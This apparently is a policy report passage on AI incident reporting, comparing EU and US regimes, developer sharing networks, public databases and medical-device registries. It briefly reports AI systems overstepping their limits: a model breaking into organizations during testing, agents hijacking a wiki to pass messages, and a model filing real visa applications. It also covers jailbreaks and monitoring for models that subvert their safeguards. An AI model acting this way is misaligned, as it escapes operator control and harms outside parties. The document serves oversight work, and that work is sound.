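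Anthropic, whose model had broken into three organizations during testing, and OpenAI both voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected organizations in the EU. As of December 6, 2026, the Commission was still assessing the replies and had not opened formal proceedings, though these could begin in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), which cites Bloomberg's coverage.

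This is good evidence for the argument about compulsion. When a company's first account is thin, a peer network can ask again, but the AI Office can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales, including for incomplete information. It is weaker evidence on fixes. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told MLex that fines are the limit of the office's power. The inquiry has also been a slow way to warn deployers. Nearly five months after the breach, the Commission had published no findings they could act on. Deployers could not have switched off an unreleased model in this case, but organizations that such agents might attack could have used the details.

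OpenAI's other reporting decisions suggest that an unclear definition leaves developers much of the choice about whether to report. Its agents took over a dormant German wiki and passed messages to each other in roughly 18,000 posts, which outside researchers discovered. OpenAI filed an incident report with the Commission, even though nobody had shown any measurable harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that an event without concrete consequences has no obvious deadline. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI signed, sets deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm, and the wiki incident did not clearly fit either category. But OpenAI filed no formal report on the RubyGems security incident, as a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

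*OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) finds that three of the code's measures include near misses in the information that developers should use when they identify and reassess risks. Developers who signed the code therefore have a reason to keep track of near misses, but they only have to report serious incidents. Under the code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may explain why a company would file when it was not sure it had to.

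### Control incidents and near misses

US agencies have tried a definition that does not depend on harm. In October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or evaluate advanced AI agents. "Super intelligence" is the current administration's term for AI.

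A control incident happens when an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or on human oversight. It counts even if it affects nobody outside. A control near miss is an event that stopped short of this but presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) gives the example of an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill out a practice form. When the practice version failed to load, the model found the real one on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. This might not count as an incident under a harm-based definition, but it looks like a control incident.

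The definitions would work fairly well for some deployers. Suppose a bank has an agent that drafts payments for a person to approve. If the agent gets around the approval step and sends a payment, that is a control incident, even if the amount is correct. If the bank's software blocks the attempt, it is probably a near miss. But if a hidden instruction in an invoice told the agent to send the money, the agencies treat the action as instructed, and the case belongs to ordinary cybersecurity. If the agent drafts a payment for the wrong amount, that is neither a control incident nor a near miss. The hospital's silent sepsis tool isn't covered either, since it took no action. The excluded problems are likely to be much more common for deployers than an agent that defies its operator.

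The last three practices, on reporting, ask organizations to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Hoefer describes channels for sending incidents and near misses to all three agencies. The practices also ask organizations to give affected outsiders a way to report to them, so a deployer would know whom to contact if an agent had entered its systems. The agencies wrote mainly for developers and evaluators, and say only that the practices "may also apply to deployers." A separate White House task force has said that developers must disclose incidents immediately and has put a defense official in charge of designing the process.

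Hoefer expects reports of near misses to show which safeguards keep nearly failing. That would help deployers who rely on the same safeguards, provided the agencies pass the lessons on.

### Medical devices

Medicine has had mandatory reporting for much longer, and the US rules bind deployers as well as manufacturers. *Global pharmacovigilance reporting* (Bernaus and Bournissen, 2026) lists the deadlines. A device manufacturer normally has 30 calendar days to report to the FDA, but only 5 working days if the event calls for urgent action or the FDA has asked for faster reports. Hospitals and other user facilities have 10 working days. They must tell both the FDA and the manufacturer about a death that a device may have caused, and must tell the manufacturer about a serious injury. Reporting a malfunction that hurt nobody is optional for them. In the EU, manufacturers have 10 days to report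 a death and 2 days to report a serious threat to public health.

These rules apply only to devices, and much of the AI in hospitals is not legally a device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed several kinds of software from the FDA's oversight, including administrative software such as scheduling and billing tools, many systems that store patient records, wellness apps, and some software that supports clinical decisions, if the clinician can independently review the basis for its advice. An ambient scribe is usually not a device, so a hospital whose scribe records an allergy the patient doesn't have usually has no device report to file. A sepsis score can be harder to classify, since clinicians often cannot see how a proprietary model calculated it.

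For AI that does count as a device, legal deadlines do not supply the denominators and AI codes missing from regulators' records. Mandatory reporting helps when a hospital wants to hide a failure. But the duty to report begins only when someone suspects the device, so errors blamed on something else go unreported, as they do in peer networks.

### Proposals for better regimes

Most proposals for reform would cover more events and make each report easier to send. According to Hoefer's summary, GovAI, an AI governance think tank, recommended in 2026 that reporting regimes cover near misses and that governments find ways to encourage candid, early reports.

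Arnold and Llerena would require reports of events likely to change what the government or public understands about risk, such as unexpected behavior or a security failure, even when nobody is hurt. Regulators could adjust the list of reportable events as they learn. In an emergency, a company could send a simple notice first and the details later. It could report less urgent matters periodically, and the law could let it combine and anonymize cases. Arnold and Llerena would also give officials powers to investigate, because current laws require little more than a date and a summary.

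Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Bloomberg Government that sweeping reporting requirements would burden both developers and deployers and could produce information that is not very useful, besides inviting lawsuits. Thierer would focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities. The concern seems more serious for deployers. Only a few companies develop frontier models, but a great many organizations use them, and a clinic with no AI specialist would struggle to decide which odd outputs a law covered.

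A mixed system would meet part of this objection. Dixon and Frase propose mandatory reports of specified incidents, voluntary reports of other incidents, and an easy way for the public to report. The Future Society, a nonprofit, similarly proposes mandatory reports for events such as deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure, and voluntary ones for near misses and operational failures. Each kind of report makes up for a weakness in the others, since mandatory rules miss whatever lawmakers did not foresee, and people leave out of voluntary reports what they would rather hide.

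Dixon and Frase also want an independent board to investigate the causes of significant incidents, as in transportation, and a common set of fields so that reports can be compared across industries. In 2024 they found no significant US bills on AI incident reporting. States have since introduced some mandatory reporting for developers, while voluntary reporting remains patchy.

Under Arnold and Llerena's plan, a professional association could receive the voluntary reports instead of a government agency. So a body such as ECRI or the American College of Radiology could collect reports of near misses from deployers, while an authority handled deaths and the worst failures. If both used the same fields, an investigator could check whether similar but harmless errors had preceded a fatal one. The plan would also let governments pass information to vulnerable companies, because one software flaw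 may affect many of them.

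## The cases for sharing among developers and for public reporting

A warning from a government or another hospital lets an organization stop using a faulty model, but usually only the developer can repair it. Some people therefore want developers to collect reports of failures and share them with each other.

Developers can trace and correct some failures more easily than a peer network can. If an update makes a model drop the word "not" from some long summaries, the developer knows when it changed the model. It can search the logs its contracts let it keep, compare complaints across industries, and correct the model for every customer at once. A peer network would have to work out much of this from outside. If the error came from a training method that other developers also use, they are the ones who could act on the technical details.

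### What a deployer can see of a hosted model

A hosted model runs on the developer's computers, and customers send it text over the internet. A hospital that uses one can keep its requests and the model's answers and compare them with what happened to the patient, but it cannot see the model's inner workings or other customers' results.

An organization that deploys a model may not know which version it is using. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *FLARE-AI* that users of online software often cannot tell one version from another, and that a fault may be impossible to reproduce once the developer has fixed it. Suppose a hospital finds on Friday that a model's summary of some notes left out a "not", and runs the same notes through the model again on Monday. If the new summary is correct, the developer may have fixed the fault, or the error may occur at random.

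A product's name alone does not identify the system that failed. Anthropic's Claude, for example, comes in several model families, versions and modes, and people reach it through Anthropic's website, a direct software connection, or other companies' products. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a fault they need to know the model, the version, the access route and the user's location. Most reporting forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box. A clinic that buys an ambient scribe from a small vendor may not know which developer's model the scribe uses.

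The developer doesn't see what happens to patients, and it may not recognize an error in its own logs. "The patient is allergic to penicillin" looks ordinary unless someone compares it with the original notes. So even a system centered on developers would need customers to report what went wrong.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Developers of frontier models already have a network of their own. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, in 2023. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes how all its members signed a voluntary sharing agreement in March 2025, after about a year of work with their experts and lawyers. By May 2026 the members taking part were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers:

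- Vulnerabilities: weaknesses that may compromise a model's safety, security or intended functionality. Examples include corrupted training data and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards.
- Threats: attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorized access to it, including who may be responsible and how they work.
- Capabilities of concern: abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks.

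Each member of the Forum decides what to send. The Forum provides a confidential channel, with legal terms meant to protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law, and connects teams working on the same risk. Recipients may use what they learn only for nine listed purposes, such as testing models, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents. The Forum has also briefed researchers at member companies on other members' published findings, including several jailbreaks from Anthropic.

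According to the Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update*, members had shared security vulnerabilities, safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks, and used them to improve their models. The Forum also used the agreement to write guidance and build test data for "dual-use" prompts, which can serve either harmless or dangerous purposes. But the Forum did not say how many reports members had shared or identify a particular fault that a member fixed as a result, so outsiders cannot tell how much the channel has achieved.

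Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) gives the most specific example. The three companies were using the Forum to detect Chinese competitors who improved their own models with answers extracted from the three companies' models, a practice called adversarial distillation. All three stood to lose business from the copying, so they had a commercial reason to cooperate. A developer has much less reason to tell its rivals that its customers are complaining about bad summaries.

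### Sharing, reporting and response

The Forum wants to keep this kind of exchange separate from legal duties to report. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief published in May, distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Suppose a developer's agent breaks into another company's systems:

- Information sharing is a continuing exchange of lessons in any direction. The developer might tell its peers about the weakness in its test environment that let the agent out.
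- Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after an event meets a set definition. The developer might have to notify the EU's AI Office.
- Incident response is the work of containing the damage and recovering from it. The developer would shut down the agent, look for the cause and help the other company.

The Forum argues that voluntary sharing is usually better for near misses and other early warning signs, which may not meet the definition of a reportable incident. Companies would share less if telling a peer could trigger a duty to tell a regulator. The Forum also warns that reporting deadlines may not give companies enough time to find the cause of an incident, and that authorities may not have the staff to act on the reports they receive.

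These points are reasonable and fit the mixed system that Dixon and Frase propose. But the Forum's members are the companies that mandatory rules would bind, so they have an interest in keeping those rules narrow. The distinction also leaves the role of deployers unclear. The Forum defines information sharing as an exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, and does not mention the organizations that use the models.

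### What deployers get from the developers' network

A few large companies, such as Microsoft and Amazon, are both members of the Forum and deployers, because they use other developers' models in their own products. Deployers such as hospitals and banks are not part of the agreement. The Forum plans to include other frontier AI companies next and is exploring exchanges with governments. It also hopes to distribute safety tools more widely, which could help some deployers.

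The agreement's scope is also a problem, because members would probably not use it for the everyday errors that deployers encounter. The Forum says the agreement is for the most serious and distinctive risks of frontier AI, and its examples of vulnerabilities are mostly attacks. Dropping the word "not" might still count as a vulnerability, since it arguably compromises a model's intended functionality.

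When a developer fixes a model, deployers benefit even if no one tells them, but the fix only helps with future summaries. The hospital also needs to know that last month's discharge notes may be wrong, so that staff can check them. If developers share failures only with each other, this warning has to come from the company whose product failed, which may fear losing customers or being sued. Google's slow disclosure of the Gemini hacks suggests that this is a real weakness.

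### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI partly addressed the problem by giving outside evaluators access to their internal work. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, because the problem behind it arose much earlier in development.

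Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun to receive employee-like access. The six team members use company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes but can require redactions. It says it cannot make everything public because some information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Evaluators can examine this material and publish their conclusions.

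METR's first publications under this arrangement, in November, suggest that it has some value. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but said the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. METR had seen a private version of the report and other internal data. Without that access, an ordinary customer would have had little basis for questioning Anthropic's account.

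Public reports can also omit important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know they are seeing only part of the evidence.

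OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes narrower projects with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Six Apollo staff will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their own or their successors' safeguards, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behavior such as deception.

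OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also thought the pilot fell short of the promise, but welcomed the choice of credible assessors.

These assessments may help deployers decide whether to trust some of a developer's claims. But the evaluators mostly study severe risks and the behavior of models inside the company. They could check whether a developer warns customers about faults it has found, but none of the projects seems to have that purpose.

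### The case for making failures public

Even if developers shared everything with each other, many people exposed to the same flaws would not hear about them. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, note that an attack on one AI system will likely succeed on another. Small developers outside the Forum may therefore have the same weaknesses as its members. Their customers need warnings too, as do people whose medical records or loan applications the models process. A public record could reach all of them, and researchers could search it for patterns across industries.

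The AI Incident Database is the best-known public record of AI failures. People submit reports, often by linking to a news story, and editors group reports of the same event under a numbered incident. Incident 1695, which was on the home page in September 2026, concerns an AI scribe in Australia that added a false claim about psychedelic mushrooms to a patient's medical record. The database seems to have listed it about five weeks after Australia's public broadcaster reported it. The headline names the patient but not the scribe, so another clinic would have to read further to see whether it might be using the same product.

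The home page displayed five recent incidents. Four relied on news stories, one of them from 2022, and the fifth on a district attorney's press release. Four of the five concerned crimes, including two cases in which police officers used license-plate readers to track people they knew. The readers may have worked as designed. Five entries are far too few to measure bias, but a record built largely from news probably favors arrests and identifiable victims. Journalists rarely hear about a sepsis tool that stops alerting in one ward. A product with no entries may be safe, or its failures may not have made the news.

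The OECD, an intergovernmental organization, runs a monitor that also draws on news coverage. One entry, *US AI Firms Collaborate to Counter Unauthorized Model Distillation by Chinese Companies* (2026), covers the Forum's work on distillation and includes an AI-generated explanation of why it counts as an incident or hazard. Distillation may well be a hazard for developers, but a hospital looking for faults in its tools would have to filter out entries like this one.

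### Sending one report to many recipients

Public records would depend less on journalists if the people who find failures could report them easily. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security organizations and incident databases. OpenAI's form for security flaws had the fewest required fields, with 4, and CISA's had the most, with 18 to 20. The total number of fields, including optional ones, ranged from 7 to 53. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports.

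Eight of the 12 systems had some arrangement for coordinating with other organizations, but the researchers found little evidence that developers publish reports or pass them to competitors whose models might have the same flaw. The Forum's confidential channel may carry some of this information without outsiders knowing. Still, someone who reports a flaw to one developer cannot assume others will learn of it. Zhu and colleagues say reporting a flaw to a dozen organizations could take a day or more.

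FLARE-AI is an open-source form for reporting AI flaws, developed with advice from 49 experts at 32 organizations. Reporters first state whether the flaw has caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form directs them to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. Otherwise, they answer six required questions and any relevant optional ones.

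The form then produces a report that other organizations' software can read, and suggests recipients based on the affected model. If a hospital named the model that was dropping "not," the suggested recipients might include the model's developer, a security agency and the AI Incident Database. The hospital could choose among them or download the report without sending it. When FLARE-AI launched as a demo in July 2026, only a few organizations had agreed to receive reports directly. Security researchers tried early versions on real flaws and suggested improvements, but nobody has yet shown that the form leads to more reports or faster fixes.

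FLARE-AI sends reports to developers, security agencies, coordinators and databases, but not directly to other deployers. If one hospital reported a problem, another hospital using the same model would hear about it only if a recipient published the report or passed it on.

### What publicity costs

People who favor closed networks reply that publicity makes organizations less candid. The Forum says that sharing loses its value quickly when participants fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage. A hospital has similar fears, and a public report might also attract press coverage. Leaving out the hospital's name would help, but staff and patients may recognize the case anyway.

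Publicity can also spread attack methods. A working jailbreak is useful to attackers until developers fix the weakness, and the Forum considers some of its material too sensitive to release. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central store of unfixed flaws could attract attackers, which is one reason FLARE-AI does not keep the reports it produces. This objection is strong for jailbreaks but much weaker for ordinary errors, since it is hard to see how an attacker could use the knowledge that a model sometimes drops the word "not."

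Software security uses a compromise called coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, allows time for a fix, and then publishes. Longpre and colleagues cite research showing that disclosure led companies to release fixes much faster. Coordinated disclosure is harder to apply to AI because a model may give a bad answer only some of the time, so people can disagree about whether the developer has fixed the flaw. Another compromise is to divide information by type. The Forum's director, Meserole (2026), told Congress that it publishes information about risks and safety practices but shares vulnerabilities and threat intelligence through a private channel.

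Deployers may still be using the flawed model while they wait for a fix. A short warning that names the product, the affected versions and a recommended precaution would often be enough for them to protect their patients or customers. They usually do not need to know how the attack works. Even a short warning, though, could give attackers a hint about where to look.

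## Whether medical registries find failures before regulators do

Deployers can send such a warning only as quickly as somebody can tell that a product is failing. Assess-AI does not appear to have published how long it took to detect a failure in any hospital AI tool, so the best evidence comes from registries of implants and other devices. Some of these registries have run for decades while regulators monitored the same products.

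### How pooling shortens the wait

Suppose an AI tool fails in a particular way once in every 20,000 uses, and each hospital uses it 200 times a day. On average, a hospital would have one such failure every 100 days. A single failure could be a fluke, so suppose staff want to see three before they call it a pattern. One hospital would wait 300 days on average for its third failure. Fifty hospitals that pooled their reports would have a failure every two days on average, so they would wait six days for the third.

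Hospitals won't recognize and report every failure. If they report only one in ten, the wait when they pool their reports rises to 60 days. At the same reporting rate, a single hospital would need 3,000 days, or more than eight years, and would probably have replaced the tool by then.

The formula is the number of failures wanted divided by the number reported per day:

average wait = failures wanted ÷ (hospitals × daily uses per hospital × failure rate × share reported)

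For the last case, this is 3 ÷ (50 × 200 × 1/20,000 × 1/10), or 60 days. This is an average, so even if the 50 hospitals reported every failure, they would wait more than ten days for the third one about one time in eight. The formula also leaves out the time to send and review reports.

The six-day estimate assumes that all 50 hospitals have the same fault, run the same version and send comparable reports. If only ten of them run the faulty version, the wait becomes 30 days. If one hospital records "wrong summary" and another records "documentation error," an analyst may not realize that the reports describe the same fault.

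The formula also works only for failures that people can recognize one at a time. Many faults merely increase the rate of something that happens anyway. Some patients bleed after a heart procedure whichever device the doctor uses, so three cases of bleeding don't show that the device is at fault. An analyst has to know how many cases to expect and decide when the excess is too large to be chance.

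### Checking a running total

An analyst who applies an ordinary statistical test every month will eventually get a false alarm, because each test can produce one by chance. Sequential testing instead compares a running total with a limit set in advance to allow for the repeated checks.

DELTA, short for Data Extraction and Longitudinal Trend Analysis, is free software that does this for medical data. Michael Matheny and Frederic Resnic, American physicians who also work in medical informatics, developed it. According to Medical Xpress' *Automation speeds clinical safety surveillance* (2017), a user can run 50 analyses at once and get an email if any finds a safety signal.

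Matheny, Normand and colleagues (2011), in *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system*, tested one of DELTA's methods on deaths within 30 days of heart bypass surgery in Massachusetts. They looked for hospitals where the odds of dying were at least twice those expected. A statistical model first used facts such as age and kidney failure to estimate each patient's risk. The software then went through the patients in order, raising the hospital's running total after each death and lowering it after each survival.

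The size of each step depends on the patient's risk. If *p* is the expected risk of death and *R* is the increase in odds that the analyst wants to detect, the software calculates *s* = ln(1 − *p* + *Rp*) ÷ ln *R*. A death adds 1 − *s* to the total and a survival subtracts *s*. When *R* is 2 and the patient's risk is 2%, a death adds 0.97 and a survival subtracts 0.03. If the risk is 20%, a death adds 0.74 and a survival subtracts 0.26. Hospitals that accept sicker patients therefore don't look worse just because more of their patients die.

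The researchers accepted a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a real doubling in the odds of death. These choices put the limit at about 4.2, so a hospital could not set off an alert with fewer than five deaths. If the odds doubled at a hospital whose patients normally had a 2% risk of dying, it would typically take a few hundred operations to reach the limit, or roughly a year's work for the average hospital in the study.

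The test covered 23,020 admissions between 2002 and 2007. The state had identified five cases in which a hospital's death rate was abnormally high for a year, four of them at the same hospital. DELTA's method found all five and raised one false alarm. One of the state's public reports came out 2 to 2.75 years after the operations it covered. The hospital later suspended its heart surgery program while it made improvements.

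DELTA would have been much faster, but the comparison slightly favors it. Much of the state's delay came from staff checking every bad outcome by hand, and the researchers tested DELTA on records that had already been checked. They acknowledge that the accuracy figures are optimistic for a live system. They suggest using the software to warn hospitals confidentially, before the state finishes its checks and publishes. They would also make it somewhat oversensitive, like a screening test, as long as someone has time to investigate the false alarms.

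### Nine months to an alert

The largest live test of DELTA involved the Mynx, a device that closes the hole left in an artery after a doctor threads a tube through it to treat the heart. Resnic, Majithia and colleagues used data from a registry that the American College of Cardiology helps run to follow 73,124 patients who received the Mynx between January 2011 and September 2013 (*Registry-Based Prospective, Active Surveillance of Medical-Device Safety*, 2017).

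Every quarter, DELTA paired each Mynx patient with a similar patient who had received a different closure device, then compared how many in each group had bleeding or other complications. It sent an alert if the difference was unlikely to be due to chance, after allowing for the repeated checks. The first alert came after nine months. Over the whole study, 1.2% of Mynx patients had a complication, compared with 0.8% of the others. The researchers later confirmed the result in another 48,992 patients.

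A single hospital probably could not have noticed this on its own. About 1,800 hospitals sent data, so each had an average of around 40 Mynx patients in almost three years. At a complication rate of 1.2%, a typical hospital would have had one complication or none.

The alert could have come sooner if the monitoring had started sooner. In *Impact of early surveillance on safety signal identification*, Majithia, Matheny and colleagues added registry data going back to July 2009 and reran the analysis. The alert then came in the third quarter of 2010, 12 months before the original. Doctors used the Mynx on 24,949 patients in the registry during those 12 months.

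The same paper estimates that a recall at the earlier alert might have prevented around 1,000 complications. This seems too high, because patients would have had some complications with any closure device. The difference between the two complication rates suggests a number closer to 400.

The Mynx study provides less evidence about whether registries find failures before regulators do. The researchers chose the device because people already suspected it of causing complications, and the FDA helped pay for the study and had staff among its authors. The agency had also used the registry before. Cardiac Interventions Today's *Postmarket Surveillance of Vascular Closure Devices* reports that the FDA received nearly 2,000 reports of serious problems with closure devices, and 36 of deaths, between 1996 and 2000. Concerned, the agency asked the College of Cardiology to help analyze registry data,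 which linked one device to a higher rate of complications. In that case, the FDA already suspected a problem from its own reports and used the registry to make a comparison that the reports didn't allow.

The cause of a statistical alert can also be disputed. In an editorial summarized in the American College of Cardiology's *NCDR Study Looks at Safety of Vascular-Closure Device* (2017), two cardiologists pointed out that doctors may have chosen the Mynx for arteries that were harder to close, and that closure devices take practice to use well. DELTA's matching could not rule this out because the registry did not record details such as exactly where the doctor had punctured the artery.

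An earlier trial of DELTA at five hospitals produced a misleading alert. In the *Data extraction and longitudinal trend analysis network study*, patients who received the Perclose closure device had about twice the usual risk of complications. Most of the excess came from one hospital, so the problem was probably how that hospital used the device. If the five hospitals had pooled their numbers without tracking where each case came from, they might have blamed the device itself.

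The Mynx stayed on the market. Matheny told Medical Xpress that doctors would probably use it less, and in June 2024 the FDA approved a related version for veins, described in the FDA's *MYNX CONTROL Venous Vascular Closure Device (VCD) 6F-12F*. Matheny also said speed matters because a manufacturer may start changing a device within two or three years of launching it, and can then argue that old findings don't apply to the current version. Developers can change a hosted AI model much more often.

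### The ASR hip

The best-known success of a registry is its early warning about the ASR hip, an implant that DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, launched in July 2003. One version put a metal cap on the top of the thighbone, and the other, the ASR XL, replaced the top of the bone. In both, metal moved against metal. In some patients, the wear released cobalt and chromium particles that damaged the surrounding tissue, and surgeons had to operate again to replace the implant. Registries call this operation a revision and compare implants by the share of patients who need one.

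Australia's national registry covers every hospital and surgeon that replaces joints. The registry's 2006 report mentioned the ASR cap, but the difference in revision rates was not yet statistically significant, according to a timeline from the Parliament of Australia. In October 2007 the registry identified the cap as having a higher revision rate than expected. *Are joint replacement registries cost-effective?* (Okafor, Nghiem and colleagues, 2025) says that no other registry had flagged the implant before.

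This was more than four years after the launch. Even daily analysis would not have helped much, because a hip usually takes years to fail. When an AI tool drops a word from a summary, the error can be found immediately.

Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), responded promptly at first. It met Johnson & Johnson in September 2007, a month before the registry's report came out. The company agreed to warn surgeons and to supply the cap only to those who took further training. In October the TGA told regulators in other countries about these steps. By May 2008, 15 surgeons had stopped using the implant, 16 intended to continue, and overall use had fallen sharply.

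The TGA's expert advisers thought the revisions were most likely due to surgeons finding the implant hard to position correctly, according to the Senate Community Affairs Committee's *Answers to Estimates Questions on Notice* (2014). Training was a reasonable response to that, but the design was also at fault. *Living with a recalled implant*, by Bitar, Krupic and colleagues (2021), explains that the socket was unusually shallow, which increased wear at its edge.

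Progress then slowed. In October 2008 the registry flagged the cap again, as well as the XL when surgeons combined it with a particular stem. By then the TGA had begun reviewing whether its process for investigating such implants was fair, and it did not resume the process until July 2009. *Additional Comments by Independent Senator Nick Xenophon* criticized the TGA because its advisers waited until December 2009 to discuss data the registry had provided in September 2008.

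In October 2009 the registry reported that the XL had a high revision rate whichever stem surgeons used. The TGA told Johnson & Johnson that it would have to justify selling the implant. The company replied that sales had fallen too far for the ASR to be viable, and withdrew both versions from Australia in December.

Surgeons elsewhere went on implanting the ASR. Bitar and colleagues interviewed patients from a Stockholm hospital that used it as late as September 2009, nearly two years after the Australian finding. According to *Framing the failure of medical implants* (Maniatopoulos, Hopkins and colleagues, 2019), the registry for England and Wales first reported high revision rates in 2009. The British regulator issued two alerts on metal hips in 2010.

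DePuy recalled the ASR worldwide in August 2010. According to the Parliament of Australia's *High revision rates*, the company had just received unpublished British data showing that 12% of patients with the cap and 13% of those with the XL had needed a revision within five years. About 93,000 people had received one of the two devices. Maniatopoulos and colleagues report a revision rate of 44% after ten years, while British guidance calls for less than 5%.

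The withdrawal in Australia came 26 months after the registry published its warning, and the worldwide recall came 34 months after it. *What is happening with hip replacement?* credits the registry with a large drop in Australian use in the meantime and with making Australia the first country to recall the ASR. But regulators in other countries heard about the problem in October 2007, and their patients could still get the implant for almost three more years, so a faster response would have saved more time than faster detection.

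A regulator can require evidence before a device is sold, while a registry can only count failures in patients who already have the implant. The FDA would not approve the ASR cap without a clinical trial. DePuy submitted trial data in late 2007, then withdrew its application in 2009, so the company never sold the cap in the United States.

Okafor and colleagues estimate that the Australian registry's benefits have been about ten times its costs, which came to A$42 million over more than two decades. Only about 5% of these benefits came directly from recalls. Most came from fewer revisions and the better health that resulted, which may be partly because surgeons stopped using implants with poor results. The estimate uses an earlier finding that the registry was responsible for 20% of joint implant recalls in Australia.

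### Thirty hip and knee implants

A famous case like the ASR could overstate how well registries work. Ren, Hoogervorst and colleagues (2025), in *Frequency of safety signals from scientific reports, manufactures, registers, and other sources*, avoided this problem by choosing ten hip stems, ten hip cups and ten knee implants at random. They looked for any safety signal published by the end of 2022 in scientific papers, the reports of five national registries, notices on the websites of regulators in 13 countries, and manufacturers' websites.

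They found signals for 21 of the 30 implants:

| Source | Implants with a signal | Implants with a signal from this source only | Implants for which this source was first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registries | 18 | 8 | 3 |
| Scientific papers | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| Regulators' notices | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Manufacturers' websites | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column covers implants with signals from more than one source, and for these, registries were no faster than scientific papers or regulators. But registries found many more of the troubled implants, including eight on which nobody else had published anything. A surgeon who relied only on regulators' notices would have missed 14 of the 21 implants.

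The notices also covered different problems from the registries. Of the 17 notices left after the researchers removed duplicates, eight concerned wrong labels and one warned of packaging that was hard to open. Registries compare revision rates, so they cannot detect a wrong label unless it leads to another operation. Regulators' notices, in turn, may not mention a high revision rate. The two sources therefore seem to complement each other more than they compete. For at least one device, the Vanguard CR knee implant, a regulator's notice described a defective part, and registries and scientific papers both reported poor results.

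Some of the registries' signals were less specific than the table suggests. Ten of the 12 signals for hip implants concerned a combination of a cup and a stem, and either part might have caused the problem. Three of the five for knees were uncertain because the registry had not described the implant precisely enough. Ren and colleagues want every source to use the same unique identifier for each device.

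Registries can also disagree, since each country sets its own threshold for an abnormal result. No registry can establish a cause alone. When the Australian registry flagged another hip cup, the Continuum, a study of Finnish registry data confirmed that it had more early revisions. A separate clinical study traced the problem to a liner that did not cover the joint well enough, so the hip dislocated more often.

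### Signals in regulators' own files

Regulators sometimes have the evidence themselves and take years to act on it. Surgeons used pelvic mesh to treat prolapse and incontinence, but it left some women with severe chronic pain. Australia's regulator, the TGA, approved the first such product in 1998 and received its first report of harm in 2006. After an American safety alert, it reviewed the products in 2008 and found a low complication rate, although hospitals and patients had probably not reported every case. It withdrew all mesh products for prolapse in November 2017.

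Kelly, Stanford and colleagues (2026), in *Signal detection of adverse events in medical devices using natural language processing*, checked whether the TGA's public database had contained a warning. The reports were free text with no standard codes, so the researchers used software that groups related words into topics. Pain was one of the most common topics. They then used three statistical methods to check, quarter by quarter, whether pain came up more often in reports about pelvic mesh than in reports about hernia mesh and other kinds of mesh.

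All three methods produced a signal by the third quarter of 2014, three years before the withdrawal. By the end of that year, the software had classified 26 of the 45 reports about pelvic mesh as concerning pain, compared with 15 of the 58 about other mesh. So a regulator could have found this problem without a registry, from fewer than 50 voluntary reports about the product.

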